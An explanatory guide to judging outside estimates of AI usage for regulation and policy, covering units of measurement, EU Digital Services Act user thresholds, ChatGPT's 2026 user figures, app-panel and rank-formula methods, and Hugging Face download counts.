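# Outside estimates of AI usage in policy and oversight: how to judge them and when to rely on them

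## What AI usage figures are and who relies on them

An AI usage figure describes how much people use an AI system, such as how many open a chatbot in a month, how often they come back, or how much computing the system needs to answer them. Regulators use these figures to decide which companies fall under a law. Researchers use them to compare countries, and companies include them in announcements to customers and investors. Only the company that runs a service has the records needed to count its use directly. Everyone else relies on samples, surveys, traces that usage leaves outside the company, or the company's own statements.

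One service can have several correct usage figures at once. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion worldwide, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page about the EU's 2022 law on online services, gives 185.6 million, which is the average number of monthly users of ChatGPT's search features in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI says it calculated the EU number solely to comply with the law and that nobody should rely on it for anything else.

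### Four kinds of source

A company-reported figure is the operator's own count. The operator sees every request, so no one is better placed to count, but it also chooses what to count and when to publish. Its data may cover only part of the service. For example, OpenAI's Signals usage data come from a sample of messages from individual accounts (the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans) and exclude accounts that a company or university manages for its staff.

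A third-party estimate comes from someone other than the operator, without full access to the operator's records. Sensor Tower and Similarweb, two firms that sell data on apps and websites, produce such estimates. So does a researcher who uses the number of chips in a data centre to estimate how many requests it could answer. Commercial estimators seldom publish their full method because the method is much of what they sell.

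A sample survey asks people whether they use AI. It is technically an outside estimate too, but it deserves its own heading because its errors are different. A survey counts people, which is hard to do from logs and devices, and it can cover every service in one question. But respondents forget, and some do not realise that a feature in their email program is AI. Results also vary by chance. For a random sample of n people in which a share p say yes, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A result of 28% from 1,000 people therefore has a margin of about 2.8 percentage points either way, before any of the other errors.

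An audited figure is one that an independent party has checked against the operator's records under a stated standard. Such figures are rare, and other figures are easily mistaken for them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes a requirement that platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU undergo an outside audit. An audit of how a platform handles illegal content does not necessarily verify its user count, so the reader has to find the auditor's statement about that number.

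A figure that a company reports about itself is still self-reported when a government republishes it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, keeps a public list of the services under its strictest supervision, with a user number for each. A note explains that the numbers are as the provider reported them and that the Commission reserves judgment on the method. The list marks the number as the Commission's own determination for only two services, Pornhub and Stripchat. The listed figure of 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT therefore comes from OpenAI, even when it is cited as "Commission data".

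### Why outsiders estimate at all

The traditional explanation, that most AI developers are private companies with no duty to publish their accounts, is less true than it was. Google, Microsoft and Meta have been publicly traded for years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly for a stock-market listing in October 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). OpenAI has filed confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, expects OpenAI to list next year.

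A stock market listing is of limited help in estimating usage because the company's disclosures are mostly financial. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure can't be converted into a number of users. A million dollars could come from one bank that has built Claude into its software or from 50,000 people who each paid $20 for a month, and people on a free plan pay no subscription. Auditors check a listed company's annual accounts but do not ordinarily check the user numbers published alongside them.

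Few laws specifically require anyone to report usage. An important exception is the DSA, which requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. These figures cover only people in the EU who use the service itself. Much AI use goes through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The DSA count for ChatGPT search does not include API use.

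Companies that do report user numbers count them differently. The Commission's list gives two monthly averages for the online shop Zalando, 74.5 million for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. Only the first exceeds 45 million, the threshold above which the DSA's strictest rules apply. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, argued that the lack of a clear counting method could decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross that threshold.

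People also use outside estimates because AI usage can change quickly. ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous count, Search Engine Land reported. Eighteen months later the number was four and a half times as large. An annual survey of a service growing this fast is out of date by the time it is published, but a data firm can supply a new estimate every month.

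### The vocabulary of measurement

An office worker might have a chatbot app on her phone, signed in with her personal email address, and use the same chatbot in a browser at work under a second account. Her word processor might also have a writing assistant that sends requests to the same company's model through the API.

An active user is an account, device or person that has used a service at least once in a period, usually a day, a week or a month. If the chatbot's operator counts accounts, this woman is two monthly active users, while a survey counts her as one. A count of phones and a count of browsers each include her once, so adding them together counts her twice. Her use of the writing assistant doesn't appear in any of the chatbot's user counts, although it uses just as much of the company's computing power.

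A visit is a single stretch of use. If she opens the chatbot in her browser on twenty working days, she has made at least twenty visits but is still one person. The Commission's list gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in active users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. These figures can't be added to count people, because nobody knows how many people made the visits. A download is the installation of an app from a store. Hers may date from two years ago, and it doesn't show that she has opened the app since.

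The DSA uses its own unit, average monthly active recipients, which is the monthly user count averaged over six months. This average lags when a service is growing fast. If the monthly count climbs evenly from 100 million to 150 million over the six months, the DSA figure is 125 million, although the latest monthly count is 150 million.

Outsiders who cannot see the accounts often use a panel, a sample of people or devices whose activity a firm records and scales up to the population. In an invented example, a firm records 50,000 phones in a country with 40 million phone owners, and 9,000 of those phones open a chatbot in a month. That is 18%, or 7.2 million users nationwide if the panel resembles the population. Because it probably doesn't, firms use calibration, adjusting their estimates based on cases where they know the true figure. If the same panel gave an estimate of 8 million users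 for another app, and that app's operator had shown the firm a real count of 10 million, the firm might multiply by 1.25 and publish 9 million for the chatbot. This correction works only if the panel misses both apps' users at the same rate, and users of a new AI service may well differ from users of, say, a weather app.

Deduplication means counting each person once, even if they use several devices, accounts or services. Without it, a service with 30 million users and another with 20 million could together reach anywhere from 30 to 50 million people.

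Estimates that start from machines use two more terms. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, while training is the earlier work of building the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used or available, measured in operations, chips, or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). An estimate of inference compute measures how much calculation machines do to answer requests, and one user who has an AI agent write software all night can need more of it than a great many people asking for recipes.

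### Four decisions that use such figures

The best-known use of these figures is deciding which services fall under a strict law. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The user count hardly needed to be precise, because OpenAI reported 159.1 million users and could have overcounted threefold without the true number falling below the 45 million threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designation when OpenAI's reported number was 120.4 million, took it as settled that ChatGPT had enough users and focused on whether a chatbot is legally a search engine. But on the same day the Commission also designated the gaming platform Roblox,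 at 46.6 million users, and an overcount of 4% would mean that Roblox was actually below the threshold. The smaller the margin to the threshold, meaning the distance between a figure and the threshold it is compared with, the more accurate the figure has to be.

The Commission also divides the cost of supervision among the large services by user numbers. Its 2025 fees came to EUR 54.8 million, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). For the 2023 fees it relied on Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the EU General Court's ruling in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), which allowed that choice in principle but annulled the fee decision on procedural grounds. Only relative size matters here. If an estimator overstates every service by a fifth, the shares stay roughly the same, but if it overstates only one, that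 service pays too much and the others too little.

Comparing countries is a looser use of these estimates, since no threshold or bill depends on the result. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, a June 2026 analysis of Similarweb data, put chatbot use at about 28% of the population on average across a group of countries in January 2026, up from 18% a year before. It uses web traffic partly because surveys cover too few countries and dates. A ministry making such a comparison needs the errors to be similar from one country to the next, which is hard to achieve with a panel that may be large in one country and small in another.

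Electricity planners can forecast the load from AI by multiplying an expected number of requests by the energy per request and adding the electricity used for training. They need the forecast years ahead, for a particular region and for the busiest hour, since a grid has to carry the peak. A count of a country's chatbot users is a poor guide to that load because the data centre that answers them may be in another country.

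### An order of work

Someone who has to act on a usage figure can work through six questions in order. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users will serve as the example.

1. What does the figure count? The unit, the service, the place and the period all need an answer. Here the period is a week, the place is the world and the service is ChatGPT as a whole. Whether the unit is accounts or people is less clear, and the office worker above shows that it matters.

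2. How did somebody make it? This one is company-reported. OpenAI gave it at a press briefing on personal AI agents, so anyone who needs the counting method will have to ask for it.

3. Who gains from it? A company that is preparing to sell shares benefits from a large number. The same company benefits from a small one when a regulator is deciding whether to supervise it. OpenAI was in both positions in 2026. That is no evidence that either of its numbers is false, but it is a reason to look at which definition the company chose for which audience. Data firms and campaigners have interests of their own.

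4. What has changed since earlier versions? In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. The rise of about a third by December is probably growth, but a new rule for who counts as active would look the same in a chart, and only the earlier definitions can separate the two.

5. What do other sources show? They have to be independent of one another. Three newspapers that repeat one Similarweb estimate amount to one source.

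6. What does the decision need? For a claim that ChatGPT is among the most widely used services in the world, 1.2 billion will do, even with a large error. If the decision turns on the number of users in one country, or on megawatts, it is the wrong figure however carefully OpenAI counted, and the work starts again at the first question.

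## Deciding what has to be counted

In the spring of 2026, Sensor Tower put Claude's monthly users at about 56 million and also at about 245 million. The smaller figure covers the phone app, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it*. The larger one comes from the firm's State of AI report, as cited in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). It probably counts unique users across the app and the website, a measure that Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) calls True Audience. The choice of unit matters much more for Claude, which many people use in a browser, than for ChatGPT, whose figure rises only from 1 billion to a little over 1.1 billion. ChatGPT therefore has about 18 times as many users as Claude if a regulator counts phone apps, and about 4.5 times as many if it counts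 both apps and websites.

Many disputes over usage figures start when two people use the word "users" to mean different things. A good habit is to write down the question, then the unit that would answer it, before looking for a number.

### People, accounts, devices and cookies

A ministry that wants to know what share of teenagers use chatbots has to count people, and only a survey does that directly. Counting accounts suits questions about what a company can do to its users, such as how many would receive a safety notice or have to pass an age check. A phone panel records devices, and the number of devices is close to the number of people where most people have one phone. Cookies are the weakest stand-in for people. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise that browser on the next visit, so it identifies one browser on one machine, and only until the owner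 deletes it.

Some companies have to convert one unit into another. DuckDuckGo, a search company that promises not to track people, has no list of users to count. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* explains that it estimates the total number of searches from the EU and uses a survey to find out how many searches an average user makes. In effect:

users ≈ total searches ÷ searches per user

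If people make 50 searches a month but tell the survey 40, the estimate of users is 25% too high. For the period to 30 June 2026, DuckDuckGo estimated that it had 22.2 million monthly users, plus or minus 1.6 million. It estimated 0.6 million for its chatbot, Duck.ai, plus or minus 618,000, so the true number could be close to zero or about 1.2 million. Both estimates are so far below the 45 million threshold that the error has no legal effect.

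### Days, weeks and months

A service might have 1,000 users, of whom 400 come every day, 300 once a week and 300 once a month. It would be correct to say that it has about 453 users on an average day (400 + 300/7 + 300/30), 770 in an average week (400 + 300 + 300 × 7/30) or 1,000 in a month.

A monthly count, which the DSA uses, suits questions about reach, such as how many people might come across illegal content on a service. A daily count is better for questions about habit or dependence, because it leaves out most of the people who use the service only occasionally. A weekly count is a compromise between the two.

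OpenAI usually publishes weekly user counts, while Google and Meta publish monthly ones, and that distorts rankings. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that, by their makers' own counts, Meta AI took 20 months to reach a billion users, Google's Gemini about 41 and ChatGPT about 44. But it used weekly users for ChatGPT and monthly users for the other two, which made the threshold harder for ChatGPT to reach. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's app alone had a billion monthly users in May 2026, at most 42 months after ChatGPT's launch, which would put it roughly level with Gemini.

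### Visits, messages and tokens

Visits help show whether chatbots are drawing readers away from search engines or news sites, but they are a poor guide to the number of users. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. This is probably because people moved from the website to the app, which web-traffic data do not cover. Downloads are an even worse guide, since people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, but only about 700 million used the service each week that summer.

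Message counts measure how much people use a service. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Use of a service could therefore grow quickly even if its number of users stayed the same. The analysis counts a user as active if they sent a message in the previous seven days, so someone who only opens the app to reread an old answer doesn't count.

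Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. They reflect the amount of computing used more closely than the other units do. A question about a recipe might take a few hundred tokens, while a large software project given to an agent can take millions.

### ChatGPT's user figures in 2026

ChatGPT passed a billion users at three different times in 2026, depending on who was counting and how. The first was in May, when Sensor Tower estimated that the app had a billion monthly users.

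ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in late July, according to internal OpenAI figures obtained by The Information and reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). On 31 July OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" without saying over what period. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that this number covered all OpenAI's products, including the programming tool Codex and the workplace product ChatGPT Work. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users in August, according to The News in Data. The July announcement therefore probably counted users over a longer period, across more products, or both.

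At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Its EU figure covers the six months to 30 September.

| Date | Figure | Who counted | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1 billion | Sensor Tower | Month | The phone app, worldwide |
| Late July | Nearly 1 billion | OpenAI, internally | Week | ChatGPT, worldwide |
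| 31 July | More than 1 billion | OpenAI | Not stated | ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work, worldwide |
| 29 September | 1.2 billion | OpenAI | Week | "Collective" users, worldwide |
| April to September | 185.6 million | OpenAI | Month, averaged over six | ChatGPT search, EU only |

The May figure and the first July figure are almost the same, but one is monthly and the other weekly, so they don't show that ChatGPT stopped growing. A monthly count also includes people who use ChatGPT less than once a week, so a billion weekly users means more than a billion monthly users. In the invented service above, the weekly count was 77% of the monthly one. At that ratio, a billion weekly users would mean about 1.3 billion monthly users, though ChatGPT's ratio could be higher or lower.

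The two figures also differ in the service they cover and the unit they count. OpenAI's weekly total includes people who use ChatGPT only in a browser, but Sensor Tower's billion does not. Sensor Tower bases its figure on app activity, while OpenAI bases its total on accounts and, at least in 2025, cookies. Sensor Tower therefore counts the office worker with two accounts once, and OpenAI counts them twice.

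OpenAI's own weekly figures are easier to compare with each other, but they include a puzzling jump. ChatGPT took more than five months to go from 900 million weekly users in late February to a billion in August, then apparently added another 200 million in under eight weeks. Growth may have sped up, or "collective," which the recap doesn't define, could mean that OpenAI had begun adding up the users of several products. If it didn't remove duplicates, a programmer who uses both ChatGPT and Codex would count twice.

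The EU figure is the furthest from the rest. Dividing 185.6 million by 1.2 billion gives about 15%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of ChatGPT's users who are in the EU. The EU count covers only the search features, which makes the share too low, and it is monthly, which makes the share too high. These numbers don't show which error is larger. Dividing by the EU's population of roughly 450 million gives 41%, but that is a share of the population only if each "recipient" is a different person. The law defines an active recipient of a search engine as someone who has submitted a query and seen results. Under Recital 77 of the DSA, which Pinsent Masons cited for guidance on the term, companies should count someone who uses both a website and an app only once, "where possible". OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how it does this.

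These figures give only a minimum for the monthly total. If OpenAI's systems registered 1.2 billion active users in one week, they registered at least that many in the month containing it, counted the same way.

### Accounts, cookies and the December dispute

OpenAI's method of counting ChatGPT users became a subject of public argument on 4 December 2026, when social media users revived a footnote from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several academic institutions. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the footnote explains that the company counts logged-in users by their login credentials and logged-out visitors by cookies. The researchers acknowledged that this can overstate the number of distinct people.

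Suppose someone uses ChatGPT with a personal account on Monday and a work account on Tuesday. On Wednesday he asks a question on a tablet without logging in, then clears the tablet's cookies, and on Friday he asks another the same way. The method in the footnote counts him as four weekly users. Overcounting grows with the length of the period. Someone who never logs in and clears her cookies every weekend counts as one user in a week and four or five in a month. The method can also undercount, since it treats a family that shares one login as a single user.

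How much this inflates the total depends on numbers that OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose, for example, that the 1.2 billion consists of 1 billion accounts and 200 million cookies from logged-out visitors. If a tenth of the accounts are second accounts, and half of the cookies belong to people already counted through an account, the actual total is 1 billion people. The difference would be smaller if there were fewer logged-out visitors.

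The footnote gives critics good reason to say that 1.2 billion probably overstates the number of people. It doesn't show that ChatGPT's growth is an illusion, because duplicates would inflate the growth rate only if their share had risen. That could have happened if OpenAI began counting logged-out visitors partway through the series. According to Radar Digital, it isn't clear when OpenAI started including them in its public figures or whether it still uses the 2025 method. The article found no proof of deliberate manipulation and no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people.

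The article also noted that OpenAI has used the 1.2 billion figure in messages to advertisers, although only people on the Free and Go plans see advertisements. An advertiser would need a count of people on those two plans in the 89 countries where OpenAI sold advertising in October.

The 2025 study has a second population that is easy to confuse with the first. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, reports that the study's findings on what people use ChatGPT for come from 1.58 million messages by logged-in adults on consumer plans. About 28% of the messages concerned writing. This doesn't mean 28% of the 700 million weekly users at the time were writing with ChatGPT, because the figure is a share of messages and the sample leaves out minors, business accounts and everyone who didn't log in.

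### Use that no user count includes

Much AI use happens inside other products. In October 2025, DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated that well over a billion people a month used standalone AI tools. That excludes tools such as the writing assistant in an email program. Built-in AI is hard to count. Meta AI is part of WhatsApp and Instagram, and some people may open it by accident. SpaceX reported 117 million monthly users for the chatbot Grok in its stock-market filing but, as The News in Data noted, didn't explain how it counts use inside the social network X.

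App figures also leave out use through an API, so they are a bad guide to a company like Anthropic. Its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion when Sensor Tower estimated that its app had 56 million users. Most of the revenue that app use doesn't explain comes from businesses and software developers.

Models that people run on their own computers leave even less trace, because the developer receives no requests to log. It may know how many times people downloaded the model, but one download can serve a single hobbyist or a whole company. This gap in the count may be growing, since BNN Bloomberg reported that many businesses were turning to cheaper models, including open-source ones from China.

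A user count also doesn't distinguish light use from heavy use. In November 2025, ChatGPT's users spent about 17 minutes a day in the app and Gemini's users about 11, according to Epoch AI. Gemini's time had risen by about 120% since March, which a chart of monthly users would not show. The count doesn't separate harmless use from risky use either. If one in a thousand of 1.2 billion weekly users relied on a chatbot in a medical emergency, that would be 1.2 million cases a week, but the user count would be the same if there were none. A health regulator needs the number of such conversations and some measure of how often the answers were wrong.

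### Choosing a unit for four common questions

OpenAI's published data can't show how many minors use AI, because its adoption series exclude users under 18. A survey of children and parents is the obvious alternative, and it should ask about all chatbots and built-in assistants together.

Sensor Tower's market shares, which might be used to judge market power, appear to count people once for each service they use. At the end of May, the shares were 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. Dividing each service's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time, which suggests that the total is the sum of all the services' users, with anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counted twice. ChatGPT's share could therefore fall without it losing any users, if some of them also started using Gemini. Shares of time spent look different, with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together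 taking nearly 90% of the time spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower.

For questions about AI's effects on work, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separates use at work from other use but leaves out accounts that employers manage. Electricity planners can ask for the amount of computing and ignore users almost entirely.

| Question | Unit to ask for | Why total users won't do |
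|---|---|---|
| Reach among minors | People under 18 who used any chatbot or built-in assistant in the past month | The total doesn't show age, and children may use AI inside other products |
| Market power | Share of time and of spending, and the number of people who use several services | People who use two services count twice, and business customers hardly appear |
| Effect on work | Workers who use AI, the hours they use it and the tasks they use it for | One user may ask a question a month and another may hand over half a job |
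| Electricity demand | Tokens or chip-hours, by region and hour | Computing per user varies enormously, and the data centre may be in another country |

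## Checking an estimate from app stores and phone panels

Sensor Tower's figure of a billion monthly users for the ChatGPT app has a clear unit and period, so the next step is to find out how good the estimate is. Apple's App Store and Google Play don't publish raw download numbers, according to AppTweak, a firm that sells app estimates. They also don't publish how many people open an app, so outside figures for an app come from a model.

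### How firms build an estimate

The most valuable input to these estimates is real data that app makers agree to share. Apptopia gets download, revenue and advertising data from more than 225,000 apps, according to its page *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* Its competitor Appfigures has real figures from hundreds of thousands of apps.

The firm then collects public store data, such as each app's chart position, ratings and price. Apptopia records 35 such items every hour in each of more than 50 countries. Using the apps that share their true downloads, the firm fits a model that predicts downloads from the public data, then applies it to the apps that share nothing. App Annie, a firm that the US securities regulator later charged with fraud, described an early version of the model to PocketGamer.biz as a graph with chart rank on one axis and downloads on the other.

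Firms usually also need a panel to estimate active users. Sensor Tower recruits its panel through its own phone apps, whose users supply data in return for using them. The panel includes only people who wanted one of those apps, so it is not a random sample, though the firm calls it representative. Sensor Tower combines the panel data with its own models and other companies' datasets before publishing a number.

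Apptopia gives a 20% margin of error for its absolute figures and says its main strength is in trends, growth rates and market shares. That margin describes the apps it covers in general, and the error for a particular app may be larger. A 20% margin would also be far too wide to show whether a service like Roblox is above the DSA threshold, since its reported EU user count exceeds the threshold by less than 4%.

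### The rank formula

The standard formula for turning a chart position into downloads is:

downloads = b × rank^(−a)

Here b is the number of downloads of the top app, and a sets how steeply downloads fall with rank. If a is 1, the app in tenth place has a tenth of the top app's downloads. Economists had already used formulas of this kind to estimate book sales on Amazon. Rajiv Garg and Rahul Telang applied the formula to apps in *Inferring App Demand from Publicly Available Data* (2013), using Apple's top 200 paid and top 200 grossing apps from April and May 2011, according to the online textbook chapter *Sales from Rank*.

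Their method didn't need sales records from app makers. A paid app's revenue is its price times its downloads, so each app on both charts provides two ranks and a price. With enough of these apps, they could estimate how steep each curve is. They found that the top paid iPhone app had about 150 times as many downloads as the app in 200th place, which corresponds to an a of about 0.95. But the charts don't determine b, because they would look the same if every app had ten times as many downloads. Estimating b requires the true figure for at least one app.

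A small error in a has little effect on estimates for apps at the top of the chart but a large effect on those lower down. In a hypothetical store, the top app has 100,000 downloads a day and the true value of a is 0.9, but a data firm uses 1.0.

| Rank | True downloads a day (a = 0.9) | Firm's estimate (a = 1.0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| 10 | 12,589 | 10,000 | 21% too low |
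| 100 | 1,585 | 1,000 | 37% too low |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50% too low |

The estimate equals the true figure times rank^(−0.1), so the error keeps growing down the chart. The error also depends on which apps the firm has true figures for. If it knows the true figure only for the app in 100th place and draws its curve through that point, it estimates 158,500 downloads for the top app, 58% too high. Someone checking a figure for ChatGPT should therefore ask whether the firm has true figures for any other very large apps.

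The formula has become less reliable over time. Adam Blacker, who worked at Apptopia, wrote that the stores probably ranked free apps by downloads alone until about 2014, when they changed their algorithms because publishers were buying their way to the top. Downloads are now only one factor. *Rise of the Planet of the Apps*, a study of Android stores, found that downloads deviated from this kind of curve even without such changes, mainly because people tend to download several apps from the same category. Firms now use more elaborate models, but these have the same basic difficulty with low-ranked apps.

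### Where the method fails

A panel can have too many of one kind of person. Suppose 40% of a country's phone owners are under 35, and 40% of those younger owners use a chatbot, compared with 10% of older owners. The true share of phone owners who use one is 22%, but a panel in which 80% of members are under 35 would show 34%. The firm running the panel can correct this by giving each older member more weight, but only if it has older members and they resemble other people their age. Weighting can't produce a count of children if the panel excludes them.

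Another problem in small countries is that few panel members may use the app at all. If k members of a random panel opened it, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is roughly 1.96/√k, as a share of the estimate. That is about 6% with 1,000 such members, 20% with 100, and 62% with 10. A firm with millions of phones in its panel worldwide can still have only ten users of a given chatbot in Estonia.

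China is the largest gap for any method that relies on the two big app stores. Google Play doesn't operate in mainland China, where people with Android phones get apps from stores run by phone makers and internet companies. Apptopia scans Apple's store and Google Play, so its method leaves out most Android downloads of a Chinese chatbot in its home market. Estimates for such apps can also leave out website use. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* reports that Aicpb.com, which tracks AI use, estimated that DeepSeek's chatbot had 33.7 million monthly users worldwide in January 2025, not counting people who used the website.

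In the same data, DeepSeek's average daily users in January were 22.2 million, or 66% of its monthly users, compared with 15% for ChatGPT. The DeepSeek figure is suspect because the app was out for only part of the month and most of its users arrived near the end, so 22.2 million probably describes a day near the peak rather than an average day. Dividing daily users by monthly users takes a few seconds and often reveals mistakes like this.

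Preinstalled assistants cause undercounts, where most people would expect overcounts. Google's Gemini comes with many new Android phones, so people may use it without ever downloading it, and a model based on downloads will leave them out. A phone panel can record their use, but they may start the assistant by holding down a button, and the panel firm has to decide whether that counts as opening the app.

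Reinstalls can inflate download counts. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cites Sensor Tower data showing that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by about 295% in a day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Someone who removed the app in protest and reinstalled it a month later may count as one download or two, depending on the estimating firm's rules.

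Sudden growth is the hardest case, because the firm has calibrated its model on apps that grew normally. In July 2023 Meta's social network Threads recorded 100 million sign-ups in five days. Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) recounts that a managing director at Sensor Tower told CNBC the launch had broken "the Sensor Tower models". App store rank doesn't help either, because an app that is already first stays first if its downloads triple. AI apps often grow this way. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's monthly users rose by 640% in the year to mid-2026 and Meta AI's by 973%. The growth is surely real, but the accuracy of these figures depends on whether the new users resemble the people in the panel.

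### Sizing DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot was available in South Korea's app stores for a month before the company suspended downloads in mid-February 2025, during an investigation by the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission's head of investigations, Nam Seok, said it had no estimate of how many people in the country used DeepSeek, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The Associated Press used an estimate from the analytics firm WiseApp of about 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January.

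WiseApp's more exact figure was 1.21 million, according to the reporter Jeong Ji-eun. Chinascope's *Chosun Chinese*, a summary of a Korean newspaper report, soon attributed to the commission a finding that DeepSeek had transferred the data of 1.21 million users to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Since Nam had no estimate in mid-February, the number probably came from WiseApp.

Another Korean firm, IGAWorks, counted far fewer users of the DeepSeek app: 191,556 on the peak day, 28 January, and 74,688 a week later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet*. Even if every day had matched the peak, IGAWorks's daily counts would add up to only 1.34 million over a week, with people counted again each day they used the app. For that total to include 1.21 million different people, almost nobody could have used the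 app on more than one day.

The two firms also disagreed about ChatGPT. Jeong gave WiseApp's weekly figure as "493", which apparently means 4.93 million. IGAWorks's figure for the last week of January was 1.80 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads*. WiseApp's figure is 2.7 times as high, even though ChatGPT is well known and almost everyone in the country has a smartphone. A gap of a few days between the two weeks can't explain the difference, because ChatGPT was growing and the lower figure is probably the later one. The firms' panels or definitions must differ, and a reader who saw only one of the numbers would not know that the estimates disagreed.

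An official figure followed in April 2025. The commission said that DeepSeek had had about 50,000 daily users during its month of service, and estimated that the company might have improperly transferred the information of around 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). But 1.5 million is exactly 50,000 times 30. If the commission simply multiplied, it counted someone who used DeepSeek on ten days ten times, so 1.5 million is the sum of the daily user counts and an upper limit on the number of people. The busiest day gives a lower limit of about 190,000 people, by IGAWorks's count.

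It isn't clear where the 50,000 came from. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had given the commission documents about its overseas transfers, so the commission may have had company data, but neither news report describes a check of user records. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without consent and told it to delete the prompts it had transferred. It would have made the same decision for 200,000 people, but a fine calculated per person would have depended on the number.

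### Downloads of open-weight models

DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates for DeepSeek's own app don't include the use of other apps and websites built on these models. The usual substitute for measuring this use is the download count on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

Hugging Face counts each web request for one particular file as a model download. By default this is a small settings file called config.json, according to its *Models Download Stats*. The count includes HEAD requests, which return information about a file without the file itself, so it can rise when nobody has received the model. It also includes repeat downloads by the same user, according to *Publisher Analytics*. To count unique downloaders, publishers have to buy access to request logs for their own models, and outsiders can't get those logs.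 For datasets, Hugging Face counts all the files that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*.

Automated systems make these download counts very hard to interpret. If a software team's tests load a model from Hugging Face 200 times a day, they add about 6,000 downloads a month. A bank that downloads the model once and serves a stored copy to 20,000 employees adds one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 open language models, described both errors and found that automated use inflates the counts of small models in particular. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia, combined.

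Researchers clean the data in several ways. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the older part of their series. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted at most one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic traffic eventually outweighs real use. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which looked at what makes models popular, removed the 670 most-downloaded models and got nearly the same results. That result supports the study's conclusions, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining downloads came from people.

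Lambert and Brand argue that the counts are still useful because other usage data show the same trends. This is fair for broad trends such as the rise of Chinese models, but the ranking of individual developers can differ between sources. Qwen leads by a wide margin in downloads, while on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek led among open models in January 2026 with 31.1% of the tokens.

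Even the all-time download count can fall. In June 2026 the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days, according to the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). A Hugging Face employee called the drop a known issue.

### How US officials used download counts

In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had increased by nearly 1,000% since January. It presented this as evidence that the R1 model had driven the adoption of Chinese AI.

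The summary gives no starting number, and DeepSeek released R1 in January, so the base may have been low. If the count is cumulative, it could also rise without any growth in monthly downloads. A model with a million downloads every month would go from one million at the end of January to nine million at the end of September, an increase of 800%.

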